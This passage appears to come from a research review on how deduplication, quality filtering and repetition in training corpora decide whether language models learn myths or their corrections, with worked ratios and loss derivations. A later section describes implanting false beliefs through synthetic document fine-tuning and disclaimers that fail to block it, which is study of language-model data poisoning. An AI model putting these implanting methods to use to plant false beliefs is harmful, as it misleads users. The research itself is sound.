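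Copies also accumulate as a corpus grows. The *DataComp-LM* (2024) team deduplicated DCLM-baseline, their filtered web corpus, in separate portions, so copies in different portions survived. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that near-duplicates made up 33 per cent of a small version of the corpus, but 83 per cent of a version built from 20 times as much of Common Crawl. The *DataComp-LM* team saw no clear harm to benchmark scores from the duplicates in their corpus, and suggested that either duplicates do harm only in large amounts or strict deduplication also removes many good documents.

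Controlled experiments do find that repetition harms models. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models on 90 per cent fresh text and 10 per cent text repeated exactly from a smaller pool. They kept these proportions fixed and varied only the number of repeats, so more repeats meant a smaller pool. The harm was greatest when a medium-sized pool was repeated a moderate number of times. The largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst at somewhere above 100 repeats. At that setting, it predicted new text only as well as a model trained without repeats on 67 per cent of the computation. The smallest, with 34 million parameters, did worst at about 1,400 repeats. The researchers suggest that limited capacity forces a trade-off between fitting the repeated documents and learning everything else.

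These models are thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, so the one-third loss doesn't predict the effect on larger models. It does give developers a reason to remove copies, but one unrelated to truth. These experiments score models by their loss on ordinary web text, and a model trained on a corpus full of differently worded myths could still score well.

### Different wordings as repeats

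Whether two documents repeat each other also depends on the model trained on them. Kazdan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 educational web pages. They translated each page into Chinese, French and German, and also made damaged versions, for example with one word in twenty missing. They then computed each version's gradient, which gives the direction training on it would move the model's weights. Documents with similar gradients have much the same effect on the model when it is trained on them.

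In weaker models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages, so language affected the gradients more than content did. In stronger models, the gradients of a page and its translation were consistently more alike than those of unrelated pages, and this difference grew with training.

In the simplified theory that the team built on this result, ρ is the share of a document's gradient, from 0 to 1, that comes from its meaning, after subtracting what all documents have in common. Their formula implies that n differently worded documents with the same meaning push the weights √(n(1 + ρ(n − 1))) times as hard as one document. For 100 documents, that is 10 times as hard if ρ is 0, because most of the pushes cancel out. It is 51 times if ρ is 0.25 and 100 times if ρ is 1. MinHash would keep all 100 documents, and the stronger the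 model, the more they would act like 100 copies of one document.

The theory covers paraphrases, but the experiment used only translations and damaged copies. Independent pages about a myth differ more than translations do, since they may share only one claim. It is therefore plausible, but untested, that separate statements of a myth reinforce each other in this way. The calculation also describes one moment in training, and the effect weakens once the model has learned the claim.

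Larger corpora seem to contain more repetition of the same content in different words. Kazdan and colleagues used a separate model to represent the meaning of 192 million documents from a corpus that had already been deduplicated, and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million documents, neighbours drew closer at a slow and predictable rate as the sample grew. Beyond ten million, they drew closer much faster. In a corpus made up entirely of machine-written text, this acceleration came at about a tenth of the size. The largest models are the best at recognising this kind of repetition, and they also train on the corpora that contain the most of it.

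### Votes and copies as signs of quality

Deduplication removes some of the effect of popularity, but developers often bring it back when they decide which documents are good. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2. It contained pages linked from Reddit posts that had at least 3 karma, Reddit's score of votes for and against. EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, a later reconstruction, describes the score as "a proxy for quality". The karma threshold probably excluded a great deal of spam, but readers also vote for links that are funny or that confirm what they already think.

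To select pages from Common Crawl for GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, with WebText, Wikipedia and books as its examples of good text. Reddit votes therefore also influenced the selection of pages that nobody had posted on Reddit.

The classifier behind DCLM-baseline works similarly. Its examples of good text are machine-written answers to instructions and the highest-scoring answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, while random web pages serve as examples of poor text. The corpus keeps the tenth of documents that the classifier scores highest. Using this classifier is still a standard method. *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses it to select documents, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it among the established ways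 of scoring data.

The classifier learned mostly a format from those votes. According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), the words that raise a document's score most include "Why", "Answer:" and "Question:". *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found well-formed, informative texts that the classifier gave a 0 per cent chance of being good, apparently because they looked like news articles. A chatty answer that repeats a myth could therefore score higher than a newspaper report on the study that disproved it. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens, since developers judge these filters by the benchmark scores of the resulting models.

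Some developers use the number of copies as a sign of quality. Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *TxT360*, deduplicated 99 snapshots of Common Crawl together with collections such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, which left about 5 trillion tokens. They recorded how many copies each document had, then repeated documents according to those counts to make a corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens. According to Penedo and colleagues in *FineWeb2*, a document with 2 to 5 copies appears 3 times, one with up to 100 copies 5 times, one with up to 1,000 copies 8 times, and one with more than that 10 times. This gives the most copied texts much less weight than they have in the raw web, but a page with two copies appears three times, more often than it did originally. Tang and colleagues report that their corpus outperformed FineWeb on several measures.

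Fang and colleagues tested whether the number of copies of a document indicates its quality. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on different selections from DCLM-baseline and scored them on 22 tasks. The model trained on a selection that reproduced the original pattern of duplicates scored 34.1. Removing all duplicates and then choosing documents at random raised the score to 41.7. Keeping one copy of each document that had at least seven raised it to 45.8, even though this discarded over 96 per cent of the corpus. Documents with many copies were more useful for training, but leaving those copies in made the model worse.

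For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues measured the share of documents that their quality filters removed at each number of copies. In French, the filters removed an above-average share of both the documents that appeared only once and the most copied ones. Most of the other languages they examined showed a similar U-shaped curve. The AI company Zyphra likewise found that large clusters of duplicates usually consist of advertisements, licence templates and other poor material.

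Penedo and colleagues therefore gave the highest weight to documents with a middling number of copies, in a step they call "rehydration". They grouped documents by number of copies and measured how many in each group the quality filters removed. Documents from the group with the lowest removal rate appear ten times, those from groups with an above-average rate appear once, and the rest fall in between. This improved benchmark scores in most of their test languages. It also avoids giving a chain letter extra weight because it circulated widely. But the filters check things such as repeated words and line endings, so a fluent article that a few dozen sites have copied can get a high weight whether or not it is true.

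### A myth and its correction

Suppose that 10,000 pages state a myth, and that 4,000 of them are copies of one article. Suppose also that 500 pages, all different, state the correction. Before duplicates are removed, pages stating the myth outnumber pages stating the correction by 20 to 1.

Suppose deduplication works perfectly and the other 6,000 myth pages each have their own wording. One copy of the article survives, which leaves 6,001 pages against 500, or 12 to 1. The *TxT360* weights then repeat the article ten times and everything else once, which raises the count to 6,010 but keeps the ratio at 12 to 1.

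The result is different if the other 6,000 pages are 2,000 articles that each appear on three sites. Deduplication then leaves 2,001 myth pages, a ratio of 4 to 1. But the weights repeat each article three times, which raises the ratio back to 12 to 1.

| Stage | 6,000 separate wordings | 2,000 articles on three sites each |
|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| After deduplication | 12 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
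| After *TxT360* weights | 12 to 1 | 12 to 1 |

The FineWeb2 weights could give the myth twice the lead it had on the original web. If documents with three copies had the lowest removal rate in the corpus, each of the 2,000 articles would appear ten times, and the myth would lead by 40 to 1.

Even the successful steps reduce the myth's share of statements less than the ratios suggest. At 20 to 1, the myth makes up 95 per cent of the statements on the subject, and at 12 to 1 it makes up 92 per cent, so a model that reproduced those proportions would give nearly the same answers in both cases. At 4 to 1 the share is 80 per cent, which is a real improvement, but the myth is still the most probable answer.

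Deduplication is thus a good remedy for one kind of false consensus, in which a single text seems to have thousands of authors because thousands of sites have pasted it. It helps little when people rewrite what they copy. If the writers of all 6,000 separate pages got the myth from the same article, those pages add no evidence for it, but developers could not tell this from the wording. To discount the pages, they would need to know where each one got its claim, which is harder than labelling documents by source.

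Deduplication can also reduce the share of pages that are accurate. Health agencies and news services distribute statements that other sites print unchanged, while people tend to retell folk beliefs in their own words. If the 4,000 copied pages had carried an agency's correction instead of the myth, the original web would have held 6,000 myth pages and 4,500 corrections, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. Deduplication would have raised that ratio to 12 to 1.

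## What a model learns when its training texts disagree

Deduplication rarely removes every copy of a myth or its correction, so the model trains on both. The training loss determines how a perfect predictor would divide probability between them.

### Why the best predictor copies the split

Suppose that 1,000 training passages answer the same question in the same context, 700 with a falsehood and 300 with the truth. If a model gives the falsehood a probability of q and the truth 1 − q, its average loss is

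L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss has its minimum of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.69 if the model treats the answers as equally likely, and to 0.95 if it gives the true answer a probability of 70 per cent. Too much confidence in the majority answer also raises the loss, which reaches 1.39 at q = 0.99 because the model then gives the answer in each of the 300 true passages a probability of only 1 per cent.

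The same holds for any number of answers. If answer i has a share pᵢ of the passages and the model gives it a probability of qᵢ, then

L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum on the right depends only on the corpus. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. The predictor with the lowest loss therefore gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the text, which is known as frequency matching.

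Such a model returns the falsehood 70 per cent of the time with random sampling and every time with greedy decoding. The training loss alone would never produce this unanimity, which comes from the decoding method. Developers can get a rate in between by lowering the temperature, which exaggerates differences in probability. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the falsehood comes up 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 per cent, of the time.

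The result also depends on whether the 700 false passages agree. If they were split evenly among seven different falsehoods, the truth would be the most probable single answer, at 30 per cent. Greedy decoding would return the truth every time, although sampling would still return a falsehood 70 per cent of the time.

Frequency matching applies separately to each context the model can distinguish. Suppose medical pages contain 250 of the true passages and 50 of the false ones, and casual pages contain the rest. The best predictor would assign the truth a probability of 83 per cent after a medical-sounding prompt and 7 per cent after a casual one, with an overall average of 30 per cent.

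A real network may do worse than the best predictor. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four existing models, of 1 to 4 billion parameters, on short biographies of invented people. A thousand of these people had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as the person's university. After training, each model gave the second biography's answer for roughly half of these people, so neither version had an overall advantage. This fits frequency matching, but it would also happen if a model consistently gave one version for each person.

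The team also compared each model with a version trained on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two versions' next-word predictions became more certain at the same rate until about layer 40. After that, predictions became less certain in the model trained on conflicting biographies but kept becoming more certain in the other. This suggests that a model can store both answers and that they compete only near the end of the computation.

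### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether truth has an advantage of its own by using mathematics, where the correct answer follows from the problem. Invented biographies cannot test this because neither version is true. The main training corpora contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and small models learned from these texts alone.

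In one corpus, the errors in the wrong solutions were random. For example, 6x + 15 − 4x might be simplified to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem contained the same mistake, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The number of correct and incorrect solutions was the same in both corpora.

Researchers usually test such models by checking whether the correct solution gets a higher probability than one wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that this test favours the correct solution when errors vary. Suppose half the solutions in the training data are wrong, and the errors take ten equally common forms. A model that only matches these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one 5 per cent, so the correct solution wins every comparison.

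Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have written:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(all wrong solutions))

Frequency matching gives a share of exactly 50 per cent, however many forms the error can take. The two measures produced very different results:

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: share of the correct solution | One false rule: share of the correct solution |
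|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions had a 9-point advantage over random errors, although the pairwise test suggested 37. A second corpus, built differently, gave almost the same share, 59.4 per cent. Small models spread probability over solutions they have never seen, so their low shares don't show a preference for errors. In a related test with no errors in the training data, the smallest model still gave the correct answer only 64 per cent of the probability.

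The correct solution had no advantage at any size when the false solutions followed one consistent rule. The shares were slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

Another experiment shows how misleading the pairwise test can be. When Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with two, choosing between them at random for each problem, the correct solution went from winning 47 per cent of pairs to 79 per cent. Its share of the probability stayed at 48 per cent, and it won more pairs only because the false share was now split between two rules.

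Correct solutions kept their advantage over random errors even when they were in the minority. With four different errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct one 20 per cent, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36 per cent. The advantage didn't keep growing with model size. In models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was between 54 and 57 per cent against random errors and close to 50 per cent against errors that followed a consistent rule.

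One false rule did lose to the truth, by 44 per cent to 56 at 86 million parameters. It changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. In another test, a digit in the problem determined which of ten errors appeared, and the models could partly learn this pattern. The correct answer's share fell to between 43 and 45 per cent, but it still beat the error that the digit selected, so the models may have just become less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov had expected models to favour whichever set of answers had the shorter description, hence the "compression" in the title, but the experiments designed to test this didn't support it.

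### Why a popular myth resembles the false rule

Careless mistakes tend to differ. People who misremember a historical date will write many different years, so a model gives each wrong year only a small probability. People who believe a popular myth, such as that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, give the same wrong answer whenever the subject comes up, and a model can predict that answer from the question as easily as it can predict the correction.

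Myths also come in groups that share an underlying idea. A person who thinks that cold air causes colds will probably warn against wet hair, draughts and bare feet too. A model could learn the underlying idea and apply it to a case that no training passage mentions, just as Krestnikov's models could apply the false rule to new problems. Krestnikov presents the consistent rule as a controlled version of the *TruthfulQA* finding that models reproduce common human falsehoods.

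A test with 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs supports the same conclusion. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in half of the training text, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs.

When the true rule has no advantage over a false one, the model tends to favour whichever is more common in its training data. The smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability than the true one on 53 per cent of problems when half of the training solutions followed the consistent false rule. That share rose to 72 per cent when 60 per cent of the solutions followed it, 85 per cent at 70 and 90 per cent at 80. The 70 per cent mix matches the case of 700 false and 300 true statements. These results don't measure how probable the false solution was. A model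 that matched training frequencies perfectly would rank the false solution first on every problem once the false rule had a majority, so this tiny model matched them with some noise.

### Raising the share of false text

Developers often update existing models with new text, so an assistant has usually learned some facts before it is trained on a myth. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when such an update contradicts facts that a model has already learned. They used Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and 52 well-established facts, each paired with a plausible falsehood. In one pair, the rubber object that hockey players hit is a puck in the true version and a ball in the false one. They wrote each version in several styles, including news, forum posts and academic prose, and varied the proportion of false statements.

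| False share of the update | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically, another 25 to 35 per cent of answers matched neither version. If 30 per cent matched neither, false answers made up roughly 10 per cent of the rest after the first update and 43 per cent after the second, close to the shares in the text. After the entirely false update, the model still gave some correct answers from its original training.

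This average hides a lot of variation. The shift toward the falsehoods was larger for concrete, familiar facts than for specialised ones, and changes often came suddenly after long periods of stability. Some of that suddenness may come from the measure, which recorded only which of the two answers was more probable. A gradual shift in probability looks sudden when the other answer becomes the more probable one.

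Early in training, the models also produced explanations to support their new answers, such as "helium has 4 protons" (it has two) for a false atomic number. Later they still gave the false answers, but their explanations became fragmented and repetitive. Scores on *TruthfulQA* mostly changed little, so a developer who relied on that test could have missed the damage.

The updates consisted entirely of statements about these 52 facts, so they were far more concentrated than any ordinary corpus. This shows what repetition can do more clearly than what it usually does. The same is true of synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model further on machine-written documents that support a chosen claim.

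### From a false answer to a later decision

A model that gives a false answer when asked directly may not use that answer consistently. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that included 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". As a control, they trained the same models on matching text that named the true capitals. When the researchers compared the two capitals directly, the models trained on the false statements gave the false capital the higher probability in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases.

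They then built a game in which the model's knowledge determines which city is chosen. A board shows the true capital, the false one and six other cities. Without seeing the board, the model answers seven questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed procedure picks the city that best fits the answers. The procedure can correct one wrong answer. It normally picks the false capital over the true one only if the model answers falsely on at least three of the four questions that list only one of the two.

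The models led the procedure to the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than the controls. The error correction explains only part of the difference. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side 42 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for models with truthful training. The false fact had less influence when a question required the model to use it than when the question asked for it directly.

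Counting only the cases where the procedure picks the false capital understates the harm, because conflicting answers can also lead it to a third city. Overall accuracy fell by 3 to 26 points. With 500 false statements per country, two of the smaller models still gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one on some facts. Those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games that switched from the true to the false capital in one model, and 12 of 18 in the other. The false statements had narrowed the gap in probability between the two capitals without reversing it, and a test that records only which capital is more probable cannot detect that change.

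Correcting a model later did not always repair the damage done by false statements. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements with false ones and afterwards trained the model on the truth. It then favoured the true capital in at least 96 per cent of direct comparisons, yet got only 10.8 per cent of games right, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never seen the false statements got 88.4 per cent right after the same correction. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they do on the web, the corrected model still got 82.7 per cent right. The severe damage may therefore occur only when training removes the truth altogether.

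The second part of the study used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The team trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text. The claim appeared in only 100 passages, less than 2 per cent of the training text.

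The models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers when asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Those trained on the corrections did so in 3 of 36, and those trained on unrelated text in 1 of 36. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, and 13 of the 15 false answers came from those ten. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. One stated that "13 people were arrested for arson".

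To find out which part of the posts had spread the story, the team wrote new passages that changed the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described the cases as arrests for arson led to claims about arrests in 58 per cent of answers. Passages that gave the false number, 183, but described the cases as charges led to no claims about arrests. Counting how often "183" occurs in a corpus would therefore miss most of what the models had learned.

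When asked how many people the police had charged, the models gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies at first, but in only 3 after further training. The numbers they gave were still too high, though, and wrong outcomes, judged by whether the reply exceeded 50 or 100, rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The posts didn't cause all of these errors, since models trained on unrelated text also reached 68 out of 96.

### Style and agreement with other texts

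Even when two claims appear equally often, a model may favour one because of the style of the texts that state it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) created two conflicting biographies for each of 1,000 invented people and told each biography five times. One might be written like a newspaper article and the other like a novel. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on both, then checked which one the model assigned a higher probability.

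The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel in 64 per cent of comparisons, and to social media posts in 61 per cent. It preferred correctly spelled text to text with spelling mistakes in 60 per cent. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even. The model still preferred the newspaper to the novel when the test sentences read like a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger models.

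Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that told conflicting stories about the same people. For some people, other texts supported the first group's version nine times as often as the second's. For others, no other text took a side and the two stories were equally common, but the model still leaned towards the first group. This preference disappeared when other texts supported the two groups equally. The model usually preferred newspapers to novels, but that preference reversed when the team arranged for other texts to side with the novels.

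Popularity can therefore influence an answer indirectly, because a source that agrees with the majority on some subjects can gain weight on others. This helps accurate newspapers and reference works if most of what people write is true. But it could also help a website that repeats popular beliefs and hurt a specialist source that often corrects them.

These are modest effects in an artificial setting. A model favours the newspaper version over the social media version in only 61 per cent of comparisons, and the scores don't show how large the difference in probability was. The experiments also compared equal numbers of texts, so they don't show how many forum posts it would take to outweigh one newspaper report.

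### Names that often appear together

A model can also give a false answer that hardly anyone has stated, because words in the question and answer often appear together. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how often pairs of names appeared in the same document in the Pile and compared the counts with the answers of models trained on it. Asked where the film *La Promesse* was made, GPT-J 6B chose France over the correct answer, Belgium. The title appeared with "France" in 3,420 documents and with "Belgium" in 87. The model also named Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs.

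In 38 per cent of GPT-J's wrong answers, the chosen word appeared with the subject more often than the correct one did. The figure was 95 per cent for the facts whose correct pairing was rarest, but this is partly true by definition, because if the right answer almost never appears with the subject, most wrong answers will appear with it more often. A simple program that chose from a short list of suitable words, always picking the one that appeared most often with the subject, got about 60 per cent of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. Relying on co-occurrence often gives the right answer, which may be why models continue to do it. Further training on correct facts raised accuracy, but the models still did worse on rare pairings. Zhang, Li and Wu likewise argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models tend to learn which words appear together rather than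 the facts that connect them.

These errors resemble popularity errors but have a different cause. Thousands of documents may mention *La Promesse* and France without any saying the film was made there. Adding accurate pages about the film's French release could even make the false answer more likely.

Newer models also seem to favour famous names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) varied the fame of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. It reports that one model chose a highly popular option 66 per cent of the time when every wrong option was more famous than the right one. Much of this follows from the design, because any wrong answer in that setting was a more famous option. But the accuracy of several small open models hardly changed with the fame of the wrong options.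 Llama 3 8B, for instance, got 45.5 per cent right with famous wrong options and 44.9 per cent with obscure ones.

The larger commercial models, however, did worse when the wrong options were famous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 67.3 per cent right with obscure wrong options and 58.7 per cent with famous ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.6 and 55.4 per cent. The questions and correct answers were the same each time, so ignorance of the answer cannot explain the whole gap. But page visits measure fame, not how often a name occurred in training, and a famous wrong option may simply be a better distractor.

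### From small corpora to the web

The derivation of frequency matching doesn't depend on scale, since developers of the largest models also minimise this loss during pretraining. But a web corpus has many cues about who is writing and for whom, and a large model can use more of them than a small one, so its probabilities may differ widely from one prompt to the next. Post-training then changes those probabilities again. A myth's share of the whole corpus is therefore a better guide to a base model's average behaviour than to any particular answer from an assistant.

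Krestnikov's 9-point advantage for correct answers is less likely to carry over unchanged. In mathematics, one set of rules produces all the correct solutions, so a model that learns the rules can solve new problems, but no rule would let it work out a person's birthday. The finding that consistent errors don't lose probability has more support, because it held in models of very different sizes and in altered Wikipedia text. However, even the largest of these models was small by current standards.

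The number of false statements used in these experiments can't be converted directly into a number of web pages. A thousand statements about one capital had a large effect because they came late in training and made up a substantial part of a small corpus. The same thousand spread through trillions of tokens, among far more pages naming the right capital, would probably have much less effect. The share of false statements is easier to apply to other training sets than the count. But Churina's team used models that had already learned the correct facts, and a model trained on a myth and its correction together from the start may learn differently.

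A model's answers about real subjects are also harder to switch than its answers about invented ones. Pham and colleagues tried to switch a model's answer by replacing the activity in one layer with activity from a model trained on only one side of the conflict. In three of their four models, this worked in 59 to 67 per cent of cases with invented people, but in only 27 to 43 per cent with real subjects. They attribute the difference partly to pretraining text about the real subjects.

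This entanglement could favor true claims. A large model has been trained on text about joints, inflammation and clinical trials, and if the correction about knuckles fits that text better than the myth does, the correction may be the more predictable answer in a medical context. But the myth also fits sayings about wear and tear and other warnings about bad habits. None of these experiments compared a real myth and its correction at equal frequency in a model large enough to have learned the related material on both sides.

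## Warnings, jokes and quotations that teach the claim they report

The experiments on conflicting texts mostly kept the true and false versions of a fact apart. On the web, both often appear in the same sentence, because people who correct a myth usually repeat it first. "Doctors have found no evidence that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" is a correction, but its last five words state the myth. Quotations and jokes also mention claims without asserting them, and a warning about a dangerous challenge often repeats the instructions.

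### How training treats a mentioned claim

In pretraining, every token adds to the loss, whatever the writer thinks of the words. If a document contains a claim c and a warning w about it, the loss depends on which comes first:

warning first: L = −ln p(w) − ln p(c | w)

claim first: L = −ln p(c) − ln p(w | c)

Here p(c | w) is the probability of the claim when the warning precedes it. If the claim comes first, the model predicts it before the warning appears. Training then makes the claim more probable, just as it would if the writer believed it, and the warning changes only the prediction of later words.

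If the warning comes first, a perfect predictor would learn to predict the claim after a warning and could leave the claim's probability unchanged elsewhere. A real model uses the same weights in every context, so learning to predict a claim after "it is a myth that" can also make the claim more likely without that phrase.

Suppose that 100 passages assert a myth, 900 mention it to reject it, and 300 state the truth without repeating the myth. Let λ be the effect of one mention as a fraction of the effect of one assertion, and ignore whatever the rejections teach about the truth. The myth then has the weight of 100 + 900λ assertions, against 300 for the truth. Its share is 25 per cent if λ is 0 and 65 per cent if λ is 0.5, and it passes half when λ exceeds about 0.22. The studies below don't measure λ for pretraining, but fine-tuning experiments suggest when it is large.

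### Implanting a false story

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly released assistant with 70 billion parameters. The claims came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What earlier training contained |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
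| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that rules it out |

For each claim, the team wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true. A language model turned each account into news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, then revised them. The team trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, one claim at a time. They measured how deeply a model believed a claim by whether it applied the claim in related tasks, held to it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represented true statements. Another model judged whether each answer matched the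 false version or the true one, and unclear answers did not count.

The trained models not only recited the false claims but usually applied them without a reminder, except when the claims were egregious. For example, models trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, were asked to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Telling models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles made only a slight difference. Egregious claims took hold less firmly. A model might use the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, yet identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

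Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, and belief in egregious claims kept growing with more. When the team replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single account, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse at applying the claim. In the earlier experiment on invented events, models likewise learned more from varied prose than from fact sheets. Models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. In the small bilingual models, by contrast, facts hardly transferred between languages.

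### Disclaimers, famous names and pretending

To test whether a model takes account of a document's status, the team added a notice to the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and had been put in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Moving the notice into training conversations had the same result.

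In this experiment, labelled assertions of a plausible claim had nearly as much effect as unlabelled ones. However, after the notice, each document asserted the claim at length, with supporting detail. The documents were more like a hoax article under a "false" banner than a fact-check that argues against the hoax.

The apparent source also mattered little. The team rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and the models' belief hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Models favored some kinds of source in the experiment with newspapers and novels, but two sources in that experiment gave conflicting accounts of the same person, while every document in the new training set here gave the same account.

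An instruction to pretend worked much better than a disclaimer. The team trained the model on conversations that began with a summary of the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to act as if it were true. When tested without these instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers. In ordinary documents, the same instruction stopped the model from believing egregious claims but only reduced its belief in others. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learns the false story as part of a role, so its usual answers don't change, but they did not test this explanation separately.

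Most jokes have neither a disclaimer nor an instruction to pretend. Readers recognise many of them by their absurdity, and the results for egregious claims suggest that absurdity also gives a model some protection against learning the claim as true. A deadpan joke about a plausible household remedy would offer less protection. This is an extrapolation, since the team did not test humour.

### Recognising a mention while reading

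The models could understand the disclaimers that they failed to use in training. When the team showed a model one of the labelled documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily found the disclaimer and recognised the document as false.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a similar difference inside Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. They translated the activity in the model's middle layers into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared more strongly when the prompt contained a false statement than when it contained none. After fine-tuning on documents that supported one false claim, the model still showed this sign of doubt about other false claims, but not about that one.

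Models do not reliably distinguish using a claim from mentioning it when they read. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* tested models available in 2024 on hateful and misleading statements, each paired with a reply that rebutted it. Experts had written the replies to hate speech, while the replies to misinformation came from social media users and recruited participants. GPT-4 classified 10.2 per cent of the rebuttals of misinformation as misinformation, and 8.9 per cent of the rebuttals of hate speech as hate speech. An older detector, built specifically for fake news, flagged 98 per cent of the misinformation rebuttals. GPT-4 made these mistakes on 15.8 per cent of the texts where it had also failed a direct test of use and mention, and on 4.5 per cent of the texts where it had passed.

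Quotation marks did not help GPT-4 recognise rebuttals of misinformation. It wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the rebuttals that contained them and about 10 per cent of the rest, although few rebuttals had them. Blunt words such as "fake", "lying" and "misleading" were more common in the rebuttals it classified correctly, and it often misclassified polite corrections about vaccines and DNA.

The remedy was a longer prompt that explained the difference between use and mention, gave worked examples, and told the model to decide which of the two a text contained before classifying it. This cut the false alarms by 59 per cent for misinformation and 83 per cent for hate speech, while correct detections fell by about 3 per cent. GPT-4 could evidently draw the distinction much better than it did by default.

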